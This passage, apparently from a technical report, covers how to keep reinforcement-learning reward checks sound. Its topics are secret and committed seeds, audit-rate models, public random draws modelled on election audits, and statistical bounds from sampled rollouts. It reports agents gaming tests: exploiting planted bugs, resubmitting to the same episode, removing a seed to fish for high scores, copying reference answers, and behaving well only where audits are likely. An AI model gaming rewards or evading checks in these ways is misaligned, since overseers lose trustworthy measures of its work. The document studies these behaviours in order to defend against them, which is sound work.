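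These figures assume that every seed is equally likely. If a program makes its 128-bit seed from the time of day in seconds, only 86,400 seeds are possible. Seeds that people choose, such as 42 or 123, are even easier to guess. Shao and colleagues recommend drawing seeds from a cryptographic source, which operating systems provide for making passwords and keys. The rest of the program must also preserve the seed's full length. If one component cuts it to 32 bits, the search takes 72 minutes again. The generator matters too, because some generators made for simulations let an observer calculate later outputs from earlier ones without learning the seed.

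An unguessable 128-bit seed does not make a test harder to repeat, because designers can record and replay it as easily as a short one. But it protects only the first use. The walker in EdgeBench improved by submitting repeatedly to the same episode, and scores from repeated tests can reveal a hidden check even to an agent that never learns the seed.

### How often to audit

A computer can easily generate new forms, but somebody may still have to audit a rollout, which means examining it closely to decide whether the agent did the task honestly. If the designers can audit only some rollouts and choose them at random, they face what economists and game theorists call an inspection problem.

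Let an exploit earn a reward of 1 and honest work earn h, which is less than 1. The designers audit each rollout with probability p. An audit catches every exploit and replaces its reward with a penalty of −f. The expected reward from exploiting is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−f) = 1 − p(1 + f).

Exploiting stops paying when this is no greater than h, which means

p ≥ (1 − h) / (1 + f).

The genuine bandit policy scored about 0.4 and the exploit scored 1. With h = 0.4 and a penalty of f = 1, the designers need to audit at least 0.6/2 = 30% of rollouts. If an audit only cancels the reward (f = 0), they need to audit at least 60%. With a penalty of 5, they need to audit at least 10%.

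Real audits miss some exploits. If an audit catches an exploit with probability d, the threshold becomes (1 − h) / (d(1 + f)). In the example, audits that catch half of all exploits double the required audit rate to 60%. If they catch 30%, the designers must audit every rollout. If they catch fewer, exploiting still has the higher expected reward even when the designers audit everything, and only a larger penalty or a better audit can deter it.

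False alarms also raise the required audit rate, because they make honest work less rewarding. Suppose an audit catches half of all exploits but also punishes 10% of honest rollouts with the same −f. Each audit then lowers the honest agent's reward by an average of 0.1 × (0.4 + 1) = 0.14, and the required audit rate rises from 60% to about 70%.

The threshold also depends on the agent's skill. An agent that earns 0.1 by honest work must be audited at a rate of 45%, while one that earns 0.8 must be audited at 10%. Designers should therefore audit most heavily early in training and on the hardest tasks. This fits the earlier finding that most models used planted exploits more as text games got harder.

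One result from Egashira's experiments with faulty verifiers also fits this model, although the experiments were not designed to test it. The policy did not learn to exploit a planted error that occurred only half the time. An honest policy solved about 86% of the problems. With h = 0.86 and f = 0, an exploit yields no more reward than honest work once it fails at least 14% of the time, and this one failed 50% of the time.

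The model assumes that the agent responds to its expected reward, and a learned policy can do so only if it receives the penalties during training. An audit after training cannot change what the policy has learned, so the designers can only reject the agent. If they train many agents and build on the ones that pass, this selection indirectly discourages exploits.

### When an announced test works better

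Unpredictability can backfire when audits are scarce. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compared exams with police patrols. Police can cover only some of the roads. If they announce which ones, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep the locations secret, drivers slow down on all roads when the expected fine outweighs the gain from speeding, and speed on all of them when it doesn't.

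The same comparison works with the figures above, where the threshold was 30%. If the designers can audit 20% of the conditions an agent may meet and they announce which ones, the agent works honestly in those 20%. If they keep the choice secret, the risk of an audit is too low to deter the agent, and it exploits in every condition. If they can audit 40%, announced audits secure honest work in 40% of conditions and secret audits secure it in all of them.

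Lazear concluded that teachers should announce what an exam will cover when pupils find learning hard or monitoring is poor, and should keep the exam open-ended for pupils who learn easily. By analogy, announced checks may suit a weak agent, one with a low h, and secret checks may suit a strong one.

Designers can also combine announced and secret checks. If they can audit only 20% of conditions, they could announce that all audits will fall within a certain two-thirds of the conditions, then secretly choose which of those to audit. The audit rate there would be 30%, just enough to make exploiting unprofitable, so the agent would work honestly in about two-thirds of conditions. It would do so in only 20% if every audit were announced, and in none if the audits were spread secretly across all conditions. The designers could choose the two-thirds in which an exploit would do the most harm.

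An agent may not distinguish audited from unaudited conditions until auditing trains it to, whereas Lazear's drivers can already tell one road from another. Anything the agent can observe that reliably accompanies an audit works as an announcement, even if the designers did not intend it. Ofria's digital organisms, for example, learned to recognise their test from its inputs. An announced check can therefore train an agent to behave well wherever people are likely to look, which makes its other behaviour harder to discover. Honest work in 20% of conditions is also worth much less than the model implies if a single exploit could cause serious damage.

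### Noise, lost failures and unfair comparisons

Repeating a check with several random settings shows designers how much the settings matter and lets them average over the results, although critics object that the verdicts are noisy. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) measures the noise from randomising the order in which a security test lists an agent's tools. A random key sets the order, and changing the key altered an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Attacks succeeded 48.2% of the time with the tools in sorted order and 29.5% with the order reversed, while the average over twelve random keys was 38.1%. A team that always used the sorted list would get the same figure every time, but that figure would overstate the danger by about ten percentage points compared with the twelve-key average.

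The noise causes more trouble when somebody can keep drawing until the result is favourable. In NetHack, a dungeon game in EdgeBench, an agent removed a fixed seed from its own program to get more variable results and so a better chance of a high score. Over 311 submissions its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. Developers can do the same unintentionally. A 300-rollout check misses a 1-in-300 bug about 37% of the time, so a team that may draw up to three times and needs only one pass will approve the faulty environment about 75% of the time. The remedy is to limit the number of draws and count all of them in the verdict.

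If designers record the seed before each rollout, they can replay and debug a failure on a fresh draw that might otherwise never happen again. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulated computer network for training defenders against cyberattacks, takes all its randomness from one seed per episode. The timestamps in its logs also come from the seed instead of the computer's clock. Episodes replay exactly with the same seed and differ with other seeds. A test runs two environments side by side in one program to confirm that neither disturbs the other's random numbers.

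The seed alone may not be enough to replay a run. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) re-executes the saved code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, under two settings. Both use the seed 123, but one also resets the generator to 123 before every interaction, so the random numbers can differ from the second interaction onwards. Designers therefore need to record the seed, when the generator restarts and, for language models, the agent's actions.

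The objection about fairness is harder to answer, because published seeds let everyone face the same test. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark of memory in robots, publishes its starting seed and runs 50 episodes per task, so an outside group gets the same initial states. With fresh draws, one agent may get easier conditions than another. Machado and colleagues noted this defect in the random starting points used in Atari, where an agent that starts late in a game of Pong cannot reach the 21 points that a full game offers.

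Designers can freeze all the agents in a comparison and then test them on the same fresh draw, but they have to check that the conditions match. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a coding agent that compared a new method with a saved baseline under the same seed, but a change in how the program ran gave the two methods different random numbers. A review step caught the difference, and the agent restored a separate seed for each problem and reran the new method.

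Comparisons over time remain a problem. If this year's seeds have become public, testing next year's agents on them is unfair, but scores on a new draw of seeds may be higher because the draw is easier. Rerunning the old agents on the new draw solves this only if they are still available and somebody pays for the computing time. That cost was one reason researchers compared Atari scores from different protocols.

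Outsiders also cannot tell from a published seed how many seeds a company drew when testing its own environment. A company that drew ten and reported the best could claim that it drew only one and passed.

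## The case for checks that are secret beforehand and repeatable afterwards

To rule out that a company drew ten seeds and reported the best result, outsiders need proof that it could not choose the seed. They also need the seed so that they can rerun the check. But the agent's developer must not learn the seed while the agent can still change. Supporters of the third position point out that the seed has to stay secret only until the verdict, and the check has to be repeatable only afterwards.

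Publishing a seed after a test proves little by itself, because the tester could have chosen it after the test. The tester can solve this with a commitment, by publishing the hash of a secret key before the test. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns any file into a 256-bit value. The same file always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with that value, so the tester cannot replace the key later without a mismatch that anyone can detect. Like a hidden seed, the key has to be long and random, because otherwise someone could find it by hashing guesses and comparing the results with the published hash.

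### The protocol step by step

Suppose an independent tester is going to check an agent that fills in the web form.

1. The tester generates a secret key K of at least 128 random bits and publishes its hash. The tester also publishes the number of rollouts, the rule for passing, a hash of the check's code, and the date and method of a future public draw. After this, the tester cannot adjust the key or the rules to suit the agent.
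2. The developer freezes the agent and publishes A, a hash of all its files, including the model's weights and instructions. The developer can no longer adapt the agent or substitute another one without changing A.
3. Somebody draws a random number R in public, by a method that neither side controls. Neither side knew R earlier, so neither could have picked a key or an agent to suit it.
4. The tester computes a seed for each rollout, s(i) = H(K, A, R, i), where H is the hash function and i counts from 1 to 300. Because of the counter, the tester cannot leave out an awkward rollout or swap in a better one.
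5. The tester runs the check, stores the records and announces the verdict. An agent with web access could look up R, but it cannot work out the seeds without K.
6. The tester publishes K and the check's code. Anyone can confirm that they match the hashes from step 1, recompute the 300 seeds and regenerate the same forms and delays.

### Trying one key after another

Without the public draw, the seeds would depend only on K, A and the counter. A dishonest tester who already had the agent could then run the check privately with one key after another, and publish the hash of a key that gave a pass. For the 1-in-300 bug, which escapes about 37% of checks, this would take fewer than three keys on average. A bug that occurs once in 60 rollouts escapes only about 0.65% of checks, but hiding it would still take only about 155 keys on average. A tester working for a rival company could search in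 the same way for a key that gave a failure.

Publishing the key's hash before the developer has finished the agent does not help if the developer and the key holder are colluding. Changing one unimportant byte in the agent's files changes A, and therefore every seed, so the developer can try different variants of the agent instead of different keys. Both searches fail if R comes after both hashes.

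The secret key K is still useful when there is a public draw R. R alone would be enough if the agent were frozen and could not see R, and if nobody could rig the draw. With K also in the formula, a developer who influences the draw still cannot predict the seeds, and if K leaks before the draw, the developer still does not know R. To choose the seeds, somebody would have to both know K and control R.

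Including A in the formula ties the verdict to one agent. It also prevents a developer from submitting two nearly identical agents and using the first one's results to prepare the second for the same tests. But agents then no longer share seeds, which would make comparisons between them fairer and more efficient. To compare several agents, testers can collect all the hashes before the draw and combine them into a single A, so that every agent faces the same forms.

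A company can still discard a check that goes badly. It could publish the hashes of ten keys, run ten checks after the draw, and reveal only a key that gave a pass. With a 1-in-300 bug, at least one of the ten would pass about 99% of the time. Testers therefore need to enter every commitment in a dated public register, and everyone has to count an unrevealed key as a failed check. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) similarly audits private data using commitments whose registration time outsiders can verify. It builds on work by Kroll and colleagues, who combined commitments with random choices to oversee automated decisions and discussed the problem of repeated draws.

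### Dice in election audits

Election officials in the United States have dealt with much the same problem for years. Voting machines can miscount, so officials hand-check a random sample of paper ballots or whole precincts. Anyone who knew the sample in advance could falsify results outside it, and voters would have little reason to trust a sample that officials chose in private.

In 2006 Cordero, Wagner and Dill proposed using ten-sided dice to select units for audit. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, describe a simplified version in which each official rolls one die to supply one digit of the unit's number. If four dice show 7, 3, 2 and 3, officials audit unit 7,323, then roll again for the next unit. According to Cordero, some officials were wary of dice because people might associate them with gambling, while others welcomed them.

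Calandrino and colleagues thought this method too easy to rig. An official who could stop one die from showing a number below five would ensure that units numbered only with low digits, such as 4,444, were never chosen. The method is also slow, taking over half an hour to choose 400 units at one roll every five seconds.

One proposal uses dice only to create a seed. Each participant, who might be a candidate, a party official or a concerned citizen, privately rolls five dice ten times, seals the 50 digits in an envelope and puts it in a transparent locked box. Officials later open the envelopes in public, combine the numbers into one seed, and feed it to a cryptographic generator whose output anyone can recompute. One honest participant is enough to make the seed unpredictable, as long as nobody else sees that participant's numbers early.

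A tester, a developer and several outsiders could draw R in this way. If they used hashes instead of envelopes, they would need a rule for participants who refuse to reveal their numbers, because the last person to reveal could calculate R first and refuse if they disliked the result.

The draw also has to wait until officials have irrevocably committed all the results, as Calandrino and colleagues advise. Officials can then safely publish the seed. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe an audit in Merced County, California, that followed this order. The auditors posted a reading of each of the 7,120 ballots on a website, so that anyone could check that the readings did not change later. Four people then each contributed two digits to a seed, which selected 198 ballots. The hand readings of those ballots all matched the posted ones.

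The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires a similar sequence. At least 32 days before an election, the state publishes the risk limit, which is the largest chance it will accept that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, counties that compare individual ballots must upload the machines' reading of every ballot, a list of where each ballot is stored, and hashes of both files. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die at a public meeting to make a seed of at least 20 digits. The state publishes the seed immediately, enters it into a pseudo-random number generator based on SHA-256, and before midnight names the ballots to check.

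Other states use dice too. In November 2026, ten employees in Pennsylvania rolled dice on a livestream to generate a 20-digit number for choosing batches of ballots (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Texas streamed dice rolls that month for its first audit of this kind (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026).

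Election audits show that officials can run such a procedure routinely, to a deadline, with members of the public taking part. These audits have no counterpart to K, because a marked paper ballot cannot react to the draw. An agent produces new behaviour during its check, so the seeds have to stay secret longer.

### Parts of the protocol in AI testing

No deployed reward validator appears to use the full protocol. A company might use it privately, but outsiders could not check the commitments. Some AI researchers use or propose parts of the protocol.

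*FLMNet* (2026), which trains models to predict clicks on advertisements, freezes its models before testing. The researchers first commit to a list of every model they will report, with a checksum for each file and the rule for deciding which model is better. Before opening the test data, a program recomputes each model's score on older data and rejects any model whose score has changed. The checksums use MD5, which is adequate for catching accidental changes but would not be adequate between parties who distrust each other, because people know how to construct two different files with the same MD5 value.

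*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments to benchmark results on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and revealing them later. So far this has been tried only in a pilot study, in which language models acting as judges changed some of their scores once the blinding ended. TRUCE, an earlier system discussed in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, commits to every item in a private test set and opens a sample for inspection. But the auditor supplies the randomness, so nobody else can check that the sample was chosen fairly.

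*Double Blind Evals* (2026) keeps the test secret permanently. It uses access rules and encrypted memory to hide the test from the model's developer and the model's weights from the tester. Its first live deployment tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private safety benchmark. The testers can reuse the questions, but outsiders cannot rerun the test.

### What the protocol does not repair

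Once a key is revealed, anyone can compute the seeds and the next agent can train on those 300 forms, so every new verdict needs a new key and a new draw. This takes almost no effort if a program generates the forms. If people write each test by hand, revealing a test set makes weeks or months of their work unusable for later verdicts, and permanent secrecy becomes more attractive.

The protocol also cannot fix flaws in the test-case generator or the verifier. An unguessable seed would not have removed the fixed order of causes and effects in the MLS-Bench data. If the form generator never produces a slow confirmation page, no seed will reveal that the verifier gives the reward twice. A verifier that accepts nonsense in all five fields will accept it under any seed. Publishing only a hash of the generator's code before the test makes regularities in the test cases harder to find, but an agent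 that has trained on the generator's output may have learned them anyway.

A rerun may also diverge when every seed is correct, because the arithmetic of large models can vary with timing and hardware. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, measured how much identical runs differ when agents rewrite numerical programs to make them faster. With each of two models, they gave an agent the same four programs 20 times. On one program, the agent with Qwen3.8-27B produced speedups between 0.51 and 100 times at the usual setting for randomness. With that setting at zero, the speedups still ranged from 1.8 to 11 times. A validator that failed any speedup above 10 could therefore pass one of these runs and fail another.

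Testers have to store the agent's actions as well as the seeds, so that outsiders can replay the actions and check whether they produce the recorded returns. If the returns involve rounding, testers should publish a tolerance beforehand. Budanaz and colleagues require whole numbers to match exactly, but allow decimals to differ by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of terms in a sum.

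The stored actions do not prove that the frozen agent produced them, since a dishonest tester could invent a transcript. Someone both sides trust can compare the agent's files with A and rerun some of the rollouts, although random variation in the agent's behaviour limits what a mismatched rollout proves. Zero-knowledge proofs can also establish facts about an evaluation without revealing the model, but they require far more computation.

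### Records that others can audit

Lindeman and Stark warn that an election audit may be "mere theater" unless officials can show that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. The equivalent for an agent is a complete record of the run. A tester can publish a hash of the records with the verdict, so that any later edit can be detected.

HackDetect, the method that Shao and colleagues introduced in July 2026, shows what such a record should contain. It looks for runs in which an agent used a shortcut and received a misleading score. It does this entirely from stored evidence, without running the agent again or rescoring its work. For each run, the researchers keep:

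- the task's specification, including which resources the agent may use and what should remain hidden;
- the agent's messages and actions, with each command, the files or addresses it touched, and a pointer to the original log;
- the work the agent submitted, with hashes and line numbers;
- the score and the grader's messages;
- where possible, a score for the same task without the shortcut.

The audit starts from the specification, because the same action can be legitimate in one task and not in another. An agent that repairs software has to read the program's files, but reading a reference solution stored beside them would invalidate the test. A filter then picks out suspicious passages, deliberately including too many. A language model examines these one at a time for evidence that the task exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. The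 model can read more of the stored files but cannot run commands or use the internet. Finally, the researchers check its findings against the original records and reject any that cite an event, file or line that does not exist.

In one task, an agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. The task mentioned an optimal 60-comparison design that was already public. The agent submitted that design, the log contained no search by the agent, and the grader gave it the full reward of 1. HackDetect classed the score as misleading because the records supported all three links.

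Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect with human labels on 53 runs that answered science questions. It found 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied from the source paper, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer. It also agreed with all 21 human labels on another set, which included runs where an agent had read a hidden file without using it. The nine missed cases are a reason to keep the records after the verdict, so that somebody can audit them again with a better method. The researchers also store the language model's prompt, settings and output, so others can trace each finding back to the evidence.

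### A public suite and a secret suite

A team that changes its environment every day will not want to organise a public draw each time, but it can get many of the same benefits by keeping two test suites. The public suite has fixed seeds, and developers can run it as often as they like while debugging. The environment passes or fails on the secret suite, whose cases developers don't see beforehand. Budanaz and colleagues use a related arrangement, with separate secret seeds for feedback and for the final grade.

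Suppose rollout 214 of the secret suite gives the reward twice. The tester shows that case to the developers and moves it to the public suite, so they can repair the bug and check that it does not return. The tester should save the form's contents and the page's delay as well as the seed, because the same seed may produce a different form in a later version of the environment.

The tester should then replace the whole secret suite, not just rollout 214. If the developers block a second submission only on form 214, the agent can still submit other forms twice, but the other 299 rollouts will probably pass again because they passed before. A fresh set of 300 could expose the remaining bug. The retired cases can all go into the public suite, as long as nobody uses that suite's failure rate to estimate how often the environment fails in general, since it contains every failure the team has found.

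This practice relies on trust in the tester, who could choose an easy secret suite or quietly replace one that produced an unwelcome result. The tester can rule out quiet replacement by publishing a hash of each suite before its first use and the suite itself after its last. But the tester could still choose easy seeds, so a check that has to convince outsiders also needs the public draw.

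## What a sampled bound check proves and what it does not

A public draw shows outsiders that nobody picked the 300 rollouts to suit the result. It also makes the rollouts a random sample that the frozen agent could not have prepared for, so a pass puts a statistical limit on how often returns leave the declared range. The limit holds only for the policies and conditions in the sample. Designers usually want to know about other policies and conditions, such as an agent that has trained for another month.

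### No violations in 300 rollouts

Call a rollout a violation if its return falls outside the declared range, and let p be the chance that a new rollout is a violation. If the rollouts are independent, n of them contain no violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. (Rollouts that share something, such as a slow server, are not independent and carry less information.) The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a sample without violations has a probability of only 5%:

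(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 rollouts the limit is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit for large samples is close to 3/n, which gives 1% here. The limit is much higher for small samples. *REIN* (2026), which concerns language models that decline questions beyond their ability, applies the same formula to correct answers. If a model never answers a question correctly in 8 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 31.2%. After 64 failed attempts, it could still be as high as 4.6%.

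The bug that gives the reward twice in 1 of 300 rollouts has a rate of 0.33%, well below the limit, so passing the check does not rule it out.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.99%, fewer than 5% of such checks would pass. The probability that a particular environment is sound also depends on how common bugs were before the check. Suppose half of a company's environments have the 1-in-300 bug and the other half have none. All the sound environments pass, and so do about 37% of the faulty ones. About 27% of the environments that pass are therefore faulty.

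### When some rollouts are violations

One violation is enough to fail the check, but the designers may still want to know how common violations are. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, extends the same reasoning. If k of n rollouts are violations, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of 5%:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05,

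where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j rollouts out of n. Software solves this with a quantile of the beta distribution.

| Violations in 300 rollouts | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 1.57% |
| 2 | 2.08% |
| 3 | 2.56% |

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which uses the method to control errors by a language model acting as judge, gives a short proof. A low count becomes less likely as the true rate rises, so if the true rate is above the limit, the count must be one of the low counts whose combined probability was below 5%.

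A lower limit is calculated the same way, from the probability of k or more violations. With 2.5% on each side, one violation in 300 gives an interval from 0.008% to 1.84%. The designers know the bug exists but have only a vague idea of how often it occurs.

The more familiar interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable here because its width is zero when no violations are observed. This would wrongly imply that 300 rollouts had proved that violations never happen. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the exact method a safe default for yes-or-no outcomes because its stated confidence level holds at every sample size.

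*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact method for acceptance tests of policies that a customer can run but not inspect. It requires 90% confidence that a policy fails in at most 5% of rollouts. A policy with no failures needs 45 rollouts to qualify, one with a single failure needs 77, and one with ten needs 306.

The experiments used 10,000 rollouts per setting, with limits adjusted for testing nine settings at once. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of rollouts, but the upper limit was 5.10%, so it was rejected. With a little random noise in its actions, the same policy failed in 4.44%, the upper limit was 4.93%, and it passed. The noise probably did not make the car safer, since the difference in failure rates is smaller than its standard error. Near a threshold, the result can depend on chance even with 10,000 rollouts.

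### The largest return in a sample

Designers who have not declared a limit may want to use the largest return they observed. If they run 300 independent rollouts of one policy and then one more, each of the 301 returns is equally likely to be the largest. The last return therefore exceeds all the others with a probability of at most 1/301, or 0.33%. After n rollouts, the probability that the next return exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1/(n + 1), and ties make it smaller. Conformal prediction, which Wan and colleagues describe in their survey of verifiers for robots, uses similar reasoning. It records a predictor's errors on held-out cases and uses a quantile of those errors as a margin for later predictions.

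The guarantee covers only one more rollout. If there are no ties, the largest of the next m returns exceeds the largest of the first n with probability m/(n + m). With n = 300, that probability is 50% for another 300 rollouts and 99% for another 30,000.

The designers can instead ask what share of future returns will lie at or below the largest return in the sample. If 5% of all returns lie above some value, the probability that 59 rollouts all stay at or below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The largest of 59 returns is therefore a 95%/95% tolerance limit, meaning that with at least 95% confidence, at least 95% of returns lie at or below it. This is the same formula as for zero violations, but with a different unknown. With 58 rollouts, the confidence would be slightly below 95%.

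No number of sampled rollouts can prove an upper bound on the return. If one rollout in a million returned 1,000, a sample of 300 would miss it 99.97% of the time. A larger sample might find that return but miss a rarer, higher one. To rule out such returns, the designers need to know something about how the environment calculates its reward.

### Limits on the average return

Some bound checks compare the average return with a declared limit. The usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent returns that always lie between a and b. With confidence 1 − δ, the true mean is no more than

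(b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

above the sample mean. The same margin applies below it. For returns between 0 and 1, 300 rollouts and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.071.

The formula needs a and b, and if the validator takes them from the declared range, it assumes the bounds it is supposed to check. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 returns 100,000 because of a bug. This adds 10 to the true mean, but 97% of samples of 300 will contain no such rollout. From any of those samples, the validator would conclude with 95% confidence that the mean is below about 1.07.

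Assuming a very wide range of returns is safer but may give a useless limit. In a navigation task that GS and colleagues tested, one policy had a mean return of 26.45 over 10,000 rollouts, and the lower limit on its true mean was −273.54. That margin of 300 corresponds to an assumed range 20,000 wide. For a walking robot with a mean return of 2,881, the same margin left an informative lower limit of 2,581. Counting violations avoids the problem, because a return of 100,000 and a return of 2 each count as one violation.

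### Other policies

The 300 rollouts in the web-form check come from ten policies, with 30 rollouts each, so the 1% limit applies to the average violation rate across the ten policies. For any single policy, 30 rollouts without a violation give a limit of 9.5%. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026), which plans robot routes under uncertainty, similarly restricts its certificate to one fixed candidate.

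The limit can extend to a policy outside the sample if that policy behaves almost identically to a sampled one. Let P(τ) be the probability of a rollout τ under the sampled policy and Q(τ) its probability under the new one. If Q(τ) is at most M times P(τ) for every rollout, adding up the probabilities of all violating rollouts gives

new violation rate ≤ M × old violation rate.

The environment's randomness contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so it cancels, and only the agents' choices of action matter. If M is 2, a limit of 1% becomes 2%.

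But M compounds with every step. If the new policy can be up to 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each action, M over 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Multiplying 1% by 13,800 gives a limit far above 100%, which rules nothing out. To reach a limit of 1% for the new policy, the designers would need about 4.1 million rollouts of the old one without a violation.

Random policies do not solve this, although they eventually try everything. With four possible actions, a trained agent that always makes the same choice can be four times as likely as a random policy to take the chosen action at each step. Over 100 steps, M is 4¹⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits. Scripted policies are worse, because M is infinite if the trained agent ever does something the script never does.

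*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a different measure of how far training has moved a policy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence K. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) K is an average of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probabilities before and after training. The probability of any fixed class of behaviour can change by at most √(K/2), so if K is 0.02, the violation rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If a language model's divergence averages 0.01 per word, K reaches 2 after 200 words, and the bound then allows a change of 100 percentage points.

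Many training methods penalise K to keep the model close to where it started. Moya and colleagues show that, in idealised training, K cannot exceed the initial rejection rate divided by the weight of the penalty. With a rejection rate of 30% and a weight of 0.1, K could still reach 3, so the penalty alone would not fix the problem with the limit.

### Agents chosen after the seeds are known

All these formulas assume that nobody chose the agent for its behaviour on the sampled rollouts. An agent that has learned to behave well only on 300 public seeds breaks this assumption and is certain to pass. If it could trigger the bug in any rollout, nearly every rollout on other seeds would be a violation, yet the formula would still put the violation rate below 1%. The formula fails because it uses (1 − p)ⁿ as the chance of a pass, when that chance is 100% for this agent.

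Designers who choose among m agents can allow for that selection by listing the agents before the draw and replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/m. For 300 rollouts without a violation, the limit is then 1.98% with 20 agents and 3.25% with 1,000. *CP-Agent* (2026), which controls the error rate of an agent for programming contests, similarly requires its users to list every candidate setting before tuning on calibration data, which are separate from the evaluation data.

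A sampled bound check cannot give a useful limit that holds for every agent training might produce. A network with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 64 billion possible settings, and correcting for that many agents raises the limit to practically 100%. Drawing new seeds after freezing the agent avoids the correction, because only one agent is then being checked. Repeated attempts at the same hidden check bring the problem back more gradually.

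### Errors that more rollouts will not reveal

A bound check examines only the rewards, even with a fresh draw. Moya and colleagues ask what anyone can learn about correctness from the rewards and everything else that training produces.

They assume a fixed verifier that gives each response 0 or 1 and accepts every correct response. Some accepted responses may be wrong. If A is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, G the probability of a correct response and H the probability of an accepted error, then

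A = G + H.

Training rewards acceptance, whether or not the accepted responses are correct. Suppose acceptance rises from 70% to 90% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 30% to 60%. The reward rises, but the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 49% to 36%. This share falls whenever the higher error rate among accepted responses removes more correct responses than greater acceptance adds.

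The initial mix of responses can determine the outcome. If there is only one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, the more probable of the two accepted responses gains on the other. In small simulations, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of errors among accepted responses. When the share was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

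They then prove three limits on what anyone can learn from the training record. The record includes every prompt, response and reward, and even the model's parameters and gradients, but no other information about correctness.

The first limit is that an alarm relying only on the training record has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with every accepted response correct in one and some wrong in the other. If training starts the same way in both, with the same random choices, the model receives the same first prompt, gives the same response, gets the same reward and changes in the same way. Every later step is then identical too, so the alarm must go off equally often in both worlds.

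We can know that errors exist without knowing which responses are wrong. Suppose one world has both correct responses and accepted errors, and a second world is identical except that their labels are swapped. The record is the same in both worlds, so any method for labelling an accepted response gives the same answer in each and is wrong in one of them. Its error probability is therefore at least one half in at least one world.

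The same swap shows that no method using only the record can guarantee a repair. A successful repair must lower H without lowering G. In the swapped world, H and G trade places, so the same change would lower the probability of correct responses.

Moya and colleagues note that outside knowledge can remove these limits on guarantees. A person can tell that nonsense in a name field is wrong because they know what a name looks like. Gaia2's test cases with known right and wrong answers supply the same kind of knowledge. A bound check uses no such knowledge. Running 30,000 rollouts instead of 300 would narrow the limit on out-of-range returns, but it would provide no more evidence about whether the accepted work is correct.

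### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues supply the missing information by auditing accepted responses. Their correction makes the errors that auditors find less likely. A simple version can also make correct responses less likely, because the same parameters produce both. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. Since A = G + H, any decrease in H then requires an equal increase in G.

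Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises acceptance fastest, and let ∇H be the direction that raises accepted errors fastest. The operation P removes the part of ∇H that lies along g. The correction is −λP∇H, where λ sets its strength. Accepted errors become rarer and correct responses more common if

λ‖P∇H‖² > ∇H · g.

The left side is the effect of the correction on H, and the right side is how much ordinary training would raise H.

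The theorem assumes exact, continuous training and smoothly changing probabilities, with audits that cover every accepted error the model can produce. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the share of errors among accepted responses at time t is at most

e^(−λκt) q₀ + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here q₀ is the initial share, κ measures the minimum strength of the correction and D is the greatest pressure towards errors from the verifier's reward. The effect of the initial share fades, but the bound allows some errors to remain as long as training keeps pushing towards them.

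Checking every accepted response is unrealistic for most tasks. Random audits can replace full checking if each accepted response has some chance of being selected. If auditors check a random quarter of them, giving each error they find four times the weight makes the direction of the training update correct on average, though it may still be wrong for a single batch.

In an experiment, Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last pair, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. The results table gives each method's average over five runs on test prompts.

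| Method | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simple push, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simple push, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

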